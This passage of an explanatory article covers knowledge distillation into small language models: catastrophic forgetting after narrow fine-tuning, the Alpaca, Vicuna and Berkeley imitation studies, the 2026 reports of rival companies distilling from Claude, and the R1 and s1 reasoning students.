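On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter student slightly outscored Magister and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter T5. Fu and colleagues attribute this to starting from Flan-T5, which had already gone through instruction training. They also specialised ordinary T5 models, which had not, and compared the two on validation questions. The 3-billion-parameter T5 rose from 0.7% to 20.6%, while the Flan-T5 of the same size rose from 13.5% to 23.8%. T5 also gained more but ended lower at the two smaller sizes.

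The 11-billion-parameter student averaged 40.8% over the four arithmetic sets, against 35.9% for LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model that was given only worked examples in its prompt. PaLM, with about 60 billion parameters, averaged 53.4%, almost 13 points above the student, though Fu and colleagues describe the student as slightly below it. The teacher averaged 78.9%.

The results also weaken the idea that models need 100 billion parameters to reason step by step. After specialisation, accuracy on GSM8K rose with the logarithm of model size, by about 4 points on average for each tripling, with no sudden jump. Fu and colleagues infer that this kind of reasoning may not be an emergent ability, one that seems to appear only above a certain model size.

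Fine-tuning improved all four students' arithmetic but lowered their BBH scores. With step-by-step prompting, all four ended at or near zero. With direct answers, the 11-billion-parameter student fell from 47.4% to 19.6%, and the three smaller ones fell to between 3% and 7%.

### Similar problems and different ones

Eleven of the 12 scores on MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP rose, so the students learned arithmetic that carries over to problems from other collections. The largest student gained the least. It improved by 11.3 points on MultiArith but only 1.1 on ASDiv, and it lost 4.1 on SVAMP. The SVAMP loss is about 20 of the 500 answers and could be chance, but this student's 11-point gain on GSM8K still brought no clear gain on two of the three sets. The smaller students started from such low scores that learning to write out a solution at all probably helped them on every set.

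The same students got much worse on BBH, which differs from GSM8K far more than these arithmetic sets do. A good score on new arithmetic problems is therefore not evidence that a student has kept its other abilities.

Even between arithmetic sets, the best student for one was not the best for another. Fu and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every 10,000 training samples. Late in training, the scores on GSM8K and on the other three sets went up and down separately. The researchers could then choose the checkpoint that did best on GSM8K validation questions or the one that did best on validation questions from the other sets:

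| Student | Checkpoint chosen on | GSM8K | Other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | GSM8K | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| 3 billion | other three sets | 21.2 | 35.0 |
| 760 million | GSM8K | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| 760 million | other three sets | 19.2 | 30.5 |
| 250 million | GSM8K | 15.2 | 21.7 |
| 250 million | other three sets | 13.2 | 22.0 |

For the 3-billion-parameter student, choosing the checkpoint by its scores on the other three sets raised accuracy on those sets by 1.8 points and lowered it on GSM8K by 2.6. Some of this difference is automatic, because the table gives validation scores, and the checkpoint with the highest validation score on a set looks best on that set even if the checkpoints differ only by chance. With 500 GSM8K validation questions, 2.6 points is 13 answers. Fu and colleagues' advice to choose checkpoints on questions like those the student will face is still sensible.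 However, the researchers used some questions from the other three sets to pick the final model, so those sets were not wholly unfamiliar.

### Examples in the prompt

Fu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter student on one prompt format at a time. When every training prompt contained solved examples, the student improved on prompts with and without examples. When none did, it improved on bare questions but gradually lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). A developer who trains only on bare questions, the usual format in distillation, may therefore get a model that can no longer make use of such examples. Fu and colleagues recommend mixing the formats.

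The students in the main experiment trained on a mix of all four formats, but their BBH scores still fell. The examples in their prompts all came from arithmetic, so they may have learned to use only examples of that kind.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, found the same limit in mT5, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual relative of T5. They fine-tuned it on RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another and accepts only the answers "True" and "False". Adding a solved example to every training prompt did not preserve its performance on other tasks. Its score on TriviaQA, a factual question set, fell from 17.6% to 0.03%.

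### Limited capacity or overwriting

Fu and colleagues argue that large models have enough capacity to do well on both arithmetic and BBH, while small ones must give up one for the other. Their comparison does not establish this, because the large models in it had not gone through the same training. PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K and 43.0% on BBH when prompted, but its BBH score might also have collapsed after fine-tuning on 130,000 arithmetic solutions.

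The rival explanation is that training on one narrow kind of text overwrites other behaviour, whether or not the model has room for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss doesn't measure whether the student still answers logic questions as it did before, so training can change the parameters in ways that alter those answers.

The timing of the losses in Fu and colleagues' results fits overwriting better. By the first checkpoint, after 10,000 samples (less than a tenth of one pass through the data), the 3-billion-parameter student's step-by-step BBH score was already zero, and its direct-answer score had fallen from about 30% to about 10%. Its arithmetic kept improving until about 90,000 samples. If arithmetic had been displacing general reasoning for lack of room, the BBH score should have fallen gradually as arithmetic improved.

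The scores also fell below the level of random guessing. Many BBH tasks offer only a few possible answers, and the counts that Kazemi and colleagues give imply that random guesses in a valid form would average about 22% or more. A student that could no longer reason but still gave valid answers would score around that level. A score of zero suggests that the students had stopped giving answers of the expected kind, perhaps because they treated every question as an arithmetic problem.

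Wang and colleagues observed this in mT5. After 300 training steps on RTE, 90% of the model's replies to TriviaQA questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to English–German translation prompts were too. Scores on six of eight other tasks fell to nearly zero. The two exceptions use the same kind of answer as RTE.

To find out what the model learns first, they randomly shuffled the RTE labels, which kept the answer format but removed any link to the questions. At the start of training, the gradients from the shuffled and real data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. By step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. The model had therefore learned the answer format first and the task later, which matches the early collapse on BBH.

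Their remedy has two stages. They first freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable numbers placed before the input, which absorbs most of the format. They then freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model, and remove the prompt when the model does other tasks. With this method, mT5 scored 92.8% on RTE, against 92.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, and kept its TriviaQA score at 17.6%, so it had enough capacity for both tasks. However, its already weak English–German translation score only half recovered, and the researchers do not guarantee that the soft prompt absorbs all of the format.

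### Forgetting in newer models

Small models can hold more general ability than Flan-T5 did. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a BBH score of 72.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, close to the 73.9% that Fu and colleagues' teacher reached with step-by-step prompting. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored only 35.8% before specialisation. The difference comes from much better pretraining, so it does not show that Flan-T5 itself had unused capacity.

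Newer and larger models still forget when the training data is narrow. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their original models and found that scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. Eight models trained on mathematical reasoning rose from 11.3% to 56.0% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, but fell from 71.3% to 52.7% on a test of following instructions. A coding model with 14 billion parameters lost 73.4 points on questions about a conversation. Models trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal often gave nutrient estimates in reply to messages that had nothing to do with food.

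Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found a gentler picture across almost 30 combinations of model and training method. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, because an average can hide such losses behind new correct answers. They then subtracted the number that lucky guesses would produce:

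F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

Here a is accuracy and k is the number of options. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on four-option questions, guessing alone would change 6.7% of the answers from right to wrong.

The student models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had small losses in most areas, moderate losses in general knowledge and large losses on questions about culture. Training on a broad mix of subjects also caused low to moderate forgetting, while training on code alone caused much more. Harmon and colleagues read the replies and found that some of the code-trained models gave a number instead of the option letter the question asked for, or put the answer inside Python code. A different method of extracting answers would therefore have measured less forgetting.

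Narrow training does not always reduce general ability. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that distilling Qwen3-8B on a single reasoning puzzle, the Wason task, changed its GSM8K accuracy by at most 2%, though GSM8K is only one test of general ability. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training on mathematics at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ sharply reduced general ability, whereas training on coding instructions at a lower rate raised the general-ability score from 68.9 to 71.5.

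### Experiments that separate the two causes

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, varied capacity and overwriting separately. They pretrained very small models, with 6 million parameters, and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. One had seen 20 tokens of text per parameter in pretraining, which leaves plenty of room, and the other 17,000, which nearly fills it. To prevent overwriting, they added a second term to the loss:

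L = L_new + λ · KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data. The KL term, weighted by λ, effectively uses a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning as a second teacher. It compares the model's predictions with the copy's on text the copy generated.

With this term, the lightly pretrained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily pretrained model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. Both causes therefore contribute to forgetting. No training method removes the limit set by capacity, but most forgetting below that limit is avoidable. Across a range of model sizes, adding the loss term reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.

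A rough calculation suggests that the arithmetic training data was too small to fill Flan-T5's capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give the 3-billion-parameter student a capacity of at least 6 billion bits. If each of the 130,000 solutions had 100 tokens and took 2 bits per token to memorise, the whole training set would need 26 million bits, or about 0.4% of that capacity. The estimates come from models with a different architecture, and Flan-T5 may have had no spare capacity before the training. Even so, such a small amount of new material seems unlikely to explain the almost total loss of performance on BBH.

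The experiments of Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, put both causes into one equation. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters in 1,500 runs, mixing different amounts of pretraining text into the new data. The loss on general text after fine-tuning followed

L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

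where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining text in the mix. A, B, E, α and β are constants for each subject. Forgetting grows with D and shrinks with N, so smaller models do forget more.

For a set of mathematics problems, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74. Mixing in 1% of pretraining text (p = 0.01) then reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger, and shrinks the middle term about 28-fold. The largest Flan-T5 has 44 times as many parameters as the smallest, which would shrink the term about 16-fold. The equation can't predict a BBH score, because it describes loss on general text and comes from models that are mostly smaller than Flan-T5. It does indicate that what a small model trains on matters more than its size.

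Another clue comes from attempts to restore lost abilities. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters unchanged and attached a small network that corrects their outputs on general questions. The network adds only about 0.13% to the parameter count, yet the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of their specialised score. A network that small could not hold that much general ability itself, so most of it must have survived in the fine-tuned models. These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters in place. Full fine-tuning, as in the Flan-T5 experiment, may destroy more general ability.

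The evidence suggests that overwriting was the main cause of the BBH collapse. Capacity probably explains some of the rest, such as why the 11-billion-parameter student kept more of its direct-answer score than the smaller ones. Repeating the training with a few per cent of Flan-T5's original instruction data mixed in would test this directly. If capacity were the limit, the GSM8K gains should shrink as BBH scores recovered.

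### Reducing the loss

Against overwriting, the simplest remedy is to keep some general data in the training mix. A developer who does not have the original pretraining data can use text that the model wrote itself. Marek and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They prompted it with nothing except the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. The KL term on these passages almost eliminated the drop on three tests of science and general knowledge. (This is a separate matter from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions to the new task.)

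When Marek and colleagues used text from another model's pretraining data, the KL term still reduced forgetting, but ordinary training on that text made it worse, probably because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that including general data in fine-tuning raised the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama models on the new task, by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque. If a share ρ of the training steps uses general data, the run takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so a mix with 20% general data takes 25% more steps.

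A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting but needs more training steps. In *Spurious Forgetting*, freezing the model's bottom layer reduced the losses from training on mathematics data. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to training examples that the model already finds easy. With ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B reached 67% on GSM8K and lost 3.8, 9.1 and 20.2 points on three measures of general ability. The weighting reduced these losses but lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 1.4%. LoRA is a less certain remedy. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, a 205-million-parameter model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

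If capacity is the limit, the student needs more parameters. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) enlarged Gemma3-1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, by duplicating part of each layer. They halved the weights that combine the copies, which kept the model's outputs unchanged. They then trained only the new parameters, about 60% of the original number. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation, or on science questions with a rigid answer format, cut the original model's score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, to nearly zero. The enlarged model kept its score and did at least as well on the new task.

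This success does not prove that the original model had run out of capacity, because freezing the old parameters also prevents them from being overwritten. Mathematics did need more of the added capacity than the other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics also changed nearly every layer, while fine-tuning on translation changed mainly a few. Specialising in arithmetic may therefore be unusually disruptive.

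A developer can also keep both models. Tang, Hua and colleagues pass the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which writes the final reply. Across their 19 pairs, this kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability, whatever the cause of the loss. But every query then needs two models, which reduces the savings from distillation. If queries are easy to sort, it is cheaper to send arithmetic to the specialised Flan-T5 and everything else to the original.

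## Imitating ChatGPT: what the copied data did and did not transfer

Fu and colleagues' student models learned one subject and lost much of their other ability. In early 2023, several groups instead tried to copy a strong chatbot's general ability by fine-tuning a small model on its replies to all kinds of requests. The first results looked so good that many people in the industry expected free models to catch up with commercial ones at very little cost.

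### Alpaca and Vicuna

Both of the best-known attempts started from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had just released to researchers. LLaMA could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with samples of these to generate 52,000 more, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the generated examples took three hours on eight graphics cards and cost less than $100.

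Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The margin of error for so few comparisons is about 7 percentage points either way, and the requests were everyday ones, such as writing emails and social media posts. The team also warned that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

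Vicuna followed later that month. It was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and training it cost about $300. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the researchers had GPT-4 generate questions in eight categories, picked ten from each, and had GPT-4 score every answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, and the researchers claimed in their headline that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They marked the claim with an asterisk and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in the accompanying note.

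The scoring scale made the result look better than it was. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, without fine-tuning, scored 513 when compared with Vicuna on the same questions. By the same arithmetic, it would have 74% of ChatGPT's quality, which is hard to believe of a model that often ignores the request. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 judged coding and mathematics poorly, and said Vicuna was weak in both.

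### The Berkeley experiment

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether small models could match ChatGPT by training on its outputs. They separated two aims that enthusiasts had treated as one. Local imitation copies a model on a single task, such as answering factual questions, while broad imitation tries to copy everything the model can do.

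For broad imitation, the Berkeley team gathered ChatGPT's replies from public sources: about 50,000 conversations from the site that Vicuna's data came from, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The requests were varied, with an average BLEU overlap of only 8% between each request and the one most similar to it, compared with 61% in a widely used instruction dataset. In a sample of 50 requests, about a third asked for a piece of writing, and 16% were about code.

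They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data. They then evaluated the students in two ways. About 70 crowd workers compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, again without knowing which was which, and could choose either answer or call them equal. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. The team also ran three standard benchmarks:

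| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects |
| Natural Questions | short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer |
| HumanEval | short programming problems |

### High ratings and flat benchmarks

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties. If two models win equally often and a share t of comparisons are ties, each is equal or better in (1 + t)/2 of cases, which is 70% when t is 40%. The rating therefore suggests rough parity with ChatGPT, not superiority. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave the same pattern, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

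Ratings stopped improving early as the team added data. With broad imitation data, accuracy on all three benchmarks stayed flat or fell below that of the original model, regardless of the amount of data. Ratings and benchmark scores both rose steadily with the size of the base model.

The human ratings and the benchmarks disagree partly because they covered different abilities. The benchmarks measured coding, but the researchers removed coding requests from the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

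The training settings may also have contributed to the falling scores. Gudibande and colleagues list a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³, reached gradually over the first 1,000 steps, and batches of 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens. At that batch size, 20 million tokens make about 300 steps and 150 million about 2,300. If every run used these settings, only the larger ones reached the full rate, which is 100 times the rate at which mathematics training damaged general ability in *Spurious Forgetting*. The higher rate could then have caused some of the harm that came with more data. The researchers suspected that chat-style training data conflicted with the benchmarks, and wondered whether mixing in pretraining data would help. Bethune and colleagues later found that it reduces forgetting.

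### Confident and wrong

To find out why people liked the students' answers so much, the team measured how closely the writing resembled ChatGPT's. They also compared two ChatGPT replies to the same request to get a rough upper limit.

| Measure | LLaMA, no imitation | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | ChatGPT's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
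| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's reply | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The first 20 million tokens brought most of the change, and by 150 million the students used lists almost as ChatGPT does. The students needed the least data to pick up an authoritative tone. This would be expected from the loss function, because patterns such as an opening overview, numbered points and a closing summary recur in thousands of training examples, whereas any single fact may appear once or never.

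In one example, ChatGPT and the student were asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for training a program by reward. ChatGPT answered that the newer methods add a critic, a network that estimates how good a situation is, and that this makes training more stable. The student's answer had the same layout, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but it described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues marked the student's whole answer as wrong. A crowd worker who does not know the subject can judge only the layout and tone, because checking the claims would take far longer than the few minutes usually spent on a comparison.

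This surface learning also made the students' text less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's replies, because they learned to decline the kinds of request that ChatGPT declines. The researchers therefore considered imitation useful for copying a model's manner when the base model is already strong, since it avoids paying people to write examples.

### Six thousand targeted questions

For the narrow test, the team took ten question-and-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set. They showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones, and in this way collected 6,000. The questions were about the kind of thing Wikipedia covers, and the answers were only a few words long. These are the scores on Natural Questions, in per cent:

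| Model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The targeted examples closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. The broad data, with more than ten times as many examples, made both models worse. The 6,000 targeted examples added 5 points to the smaller model's score and 7 to the larger one's, while going from 7 to 13 billion parameters without imitation added 3. The paper's advice to develop better base models is sound for broad ability, but a small amount of the right data can help more on a single well-defined task.

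Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation improves a student on tasks that the training data covers well and does little elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' arithmetic students fit this description. But data can cover a task without containing the answers to the test questions. Here, 6,000 questions on assorted topics cannot have contained most of those answers, so the facts must mostly have been in LLaMA already. The students probably learned what kind of question to expect and how to answer it in two or three words.

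That would also explain some of the damage from the broad data. On Natural Questions, an answer is correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly. A student trained to reply in full, friendly paragraphs can include the right name and still score zero. Harmon and colleagues found a similar effect in code-trained models that answered in the wrong form. Scoring the broad students' replies by content would have shown how much factual accuracy they had actually lost.

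### Why facts transfer poorly

The researchers favour the view that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. This is plausible because LLaMA was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, and even 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies add only 0.015% to that. The researchers estimate that matching ChatGPT broadly from such a base would take a very diverse dataset close to pretraining scale, and they doubt that collecting one would be worthwhile.

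Copying a better-informed teacher may do harm. One of the ten original questions asks who plays the medical examiner in the television series *Hawaii Five-O*, and the answer is Masi Oka. Training on this example makes a student that already associates the actor with the role more likely to answer correctly, but it trains a student that doesn't to name an actor it has no basis for choosing. After many such examples, the student learns to guess confidently. Gudibande and colleagues take this argument from John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and suggest that developers may want to avoid teaching new facts in fine-tuning. They did not test the argument by comparing questions LLaMA could already answer with those it could not.

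They also give reasons for caution about their own results. The benchmarks may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate the gap between it and the students. They used only supervised fine-tuning, although they could also have used ChatGPT to score the students' own attempts. Their broad data came from what people had posted online and was not chosen to fill gaps in the students' abilities.

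A later experiment suggests that suitable data is not always enough. In *The Distillation Game*, the Llama-3.2-3B student's score rose from under 1% to more than 50% on GSM8K, but only from 1.01% to between 12.09% and 16.33% on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. Training on just the questions and final answers brought it to 11.25% on MATH. The teachers' reasoning therefore added about 50 points on GSM8K and at most about 5 on MATH, probably because a 3-billion-parameter model could not follow many of the harder solutions. The low starting scores also exaggerate the gains. Dai and colleagues got 30% on GSM8K from a Llama-3.2-3B without further training, so part of what the students learned was again how to give an answer.

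### Distillation between rivals in 2026

The broad-imitation question came back in 2026, with far more data and much stronger students. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, against its terms of service, to improve their own models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger totals, for more companies:

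| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

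The February total alone is about 300 times the number of examples used to train Alpaca. The difference in tokens is probably greater, because an exchange in which a model writes software is much longer than a chat reply. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 1,000 to 2,700 times the largest dataset in the Berkeley experiment, and 15% to 40% of LLaMA's pretraining text. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would exceed LLaMA's entire pretraining set.

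Some of this text would have been used for purposes other than training a student to imitate Claude. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which produces a score rather than a worked solution. Lambert adds that developers often use a strong model to clean up data they already have, using many tokens to get a few good ones.

The companies' requests also differed from the 2023 data. According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on coding and software tool use, and Moonshot on those plus data analysis and computer vision. In effect, this is narrow imitation, which worked in the Berkeley experiment, repeated in several valuable areas. The student models also began from much better base models than LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's behaviour, so their results give no reason to expect these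 campaigns to fail.

Anthropic states that distillation in its own research gave significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It also states that better general reasoning can raise a student's ability in fields the exchanges hardly mention. If so, a student can improve on tasks its training data does not cover, at least when the data contains reasoning that applies to many tasks. The Berkeley team did not see this, but ChatGPT's replies in their data were mostly finished answers, and their students were weak. Anthropic's report gives no scores or student sizes for this research, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is or how far it spreads.

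Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it, whereas the Berkeley student models became less toxic. Both can be true, because the Berkeley data included ChatGPT's refusals, while a company that collects mainly solutions to coding tasks has few refusals to train on. Safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters on requests, cannot transfer through its outputs.

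### How much the teacher's text contributes

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that it considerably shortens development and lowers its cost. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). These sources establish that the practice is common, but a count of exchanges does not measure how much better the resulting models are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes this point about the disclosures. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026),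 who want distillation curbed, call its influence only "plausibly significant".

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. He thinks the February volumes for MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Adding a teacher's text can also make a student unexpectedly worse, and finding out which text helps is itself a research problem. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that distilled data is most useful for starting a model off in a new area, such as advanced physics problems. The model then goes through a long process of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own scored attempts, and he expects this stage to account for a growing share of final performance. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

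A researcher at the AI company Zyphra takes a similar view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Distilled text gives a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but developers have other ways to get one. They can sample many of the model's own solutions and train it on the correct ones, or pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. On this account, companies distil because it is much cheaper, and losing access to the teacher would slow them only a little.

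Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. The agencies describe time and money saved, while Lambert and the Zyphra researcher ask how good the final model would have been without the teacher. Distillation could save a company months of work and still add little to the final model's ability. Both sides also have a stake in the question. Anthropic sells the model that its rivals are copying, Lambert builds open models with synthetic data, and Zyphra distils from other models itself.

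In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (July 2026), Sokhansanj argues that lawyers and politicians should find out how much distillation contributes to a model's performance before adopting new restrictions. He notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies in Anthropic's February report, yet makes some of China's strongest models. He supports action against unlawful access, but opposes rules that would treat a model's outputs as its developer's property, because they could also block the ordinary distillation that produces small open models. He would accept stronger measures if research shows a serious safety risk.

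His DeepSeek example has weakened since then. Anthropic's September report attributes about 80 times as many exchanges to the company in two weeks of July as the entire February count. The agencies also say that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least 2024 and used the results to train R1 and V3. But exchanges from July 2026 cannot explain the quality of models that DeepSeek released earlier. The February count covered only what one American company had detected.

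Sokhansanj suggests that a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether freely available models would give the same benefit. The Berkeley experiment offers a workable design. Researchers could train copies of one strong open model with and without a rival's text, give both the same reinforcement learning, and then test them on tasks the text covers and tasks it does not. They should also record how much computing each copy needed to reach a given score, because the agencies' claim is about time and cost.

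## Distilling long reasoning into very small models

In 2025, developers went back to fine-tuning students on a teacher's worked solutions, but used much longer ones. Ho and colleagues had cut off their teacher's rationales at 128 tokens. The new teachers were reasoning models, which write hundreds or thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections before they answer. Students with about 30 billion parameters learned a great deal from this text, but those with 3 billion or fewer often did better with shorter solutions.

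### DeepSeek's distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built such a teacher by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was right and in the requested format, not on the reasoning. During training, the answers grew longer and the model began to recheck its own steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added training stages on more readable examples to produce R1.

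DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing open models on R1's solutions, without using reinforcement learning on the students. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these students include versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples, six times as many as Fu and colleagues had used for arithmetic. DeepSeek reports that they outperformed both the instruction-tuned versions of the originals and small models that it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. Direct reinforcement learning probably did worse because it needs the model to find some correct solutions by itself, and a small model rarely solves a hard problem.

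### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried to get a similar effect from as little data as possible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics cards.

Most of the work went into choosing the examples. The team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, had Gemini solve them, and removed failed requests and badly formatted items. They then dropped every question that either the 7-billion or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 could solve, which left 24,496. To fill most of the final set, they repeatedly picked a subject area at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long solutions. They did not require the solutions to be correct, and their grader judged only 53.6% of those in the final set to be right.

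They also made the student think for longer with a method they call budget forcing. When the student is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the marker that ends it and inserts the word "Wait", so the student continues. In one example, the student had counted two r's in "raspberry", then rechecked the letters and counted three.

The table compares models by their percentage scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. The scores for R1 and its student come from DeepSeek's report.

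| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

With a thousand training examples, s1 achieved about half of the R1 student's improvement on AIME and more than four fifths of its improvement on MATH-500. The comparison isn't exact because the two students had different teachers. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from budget forcing is two problems.

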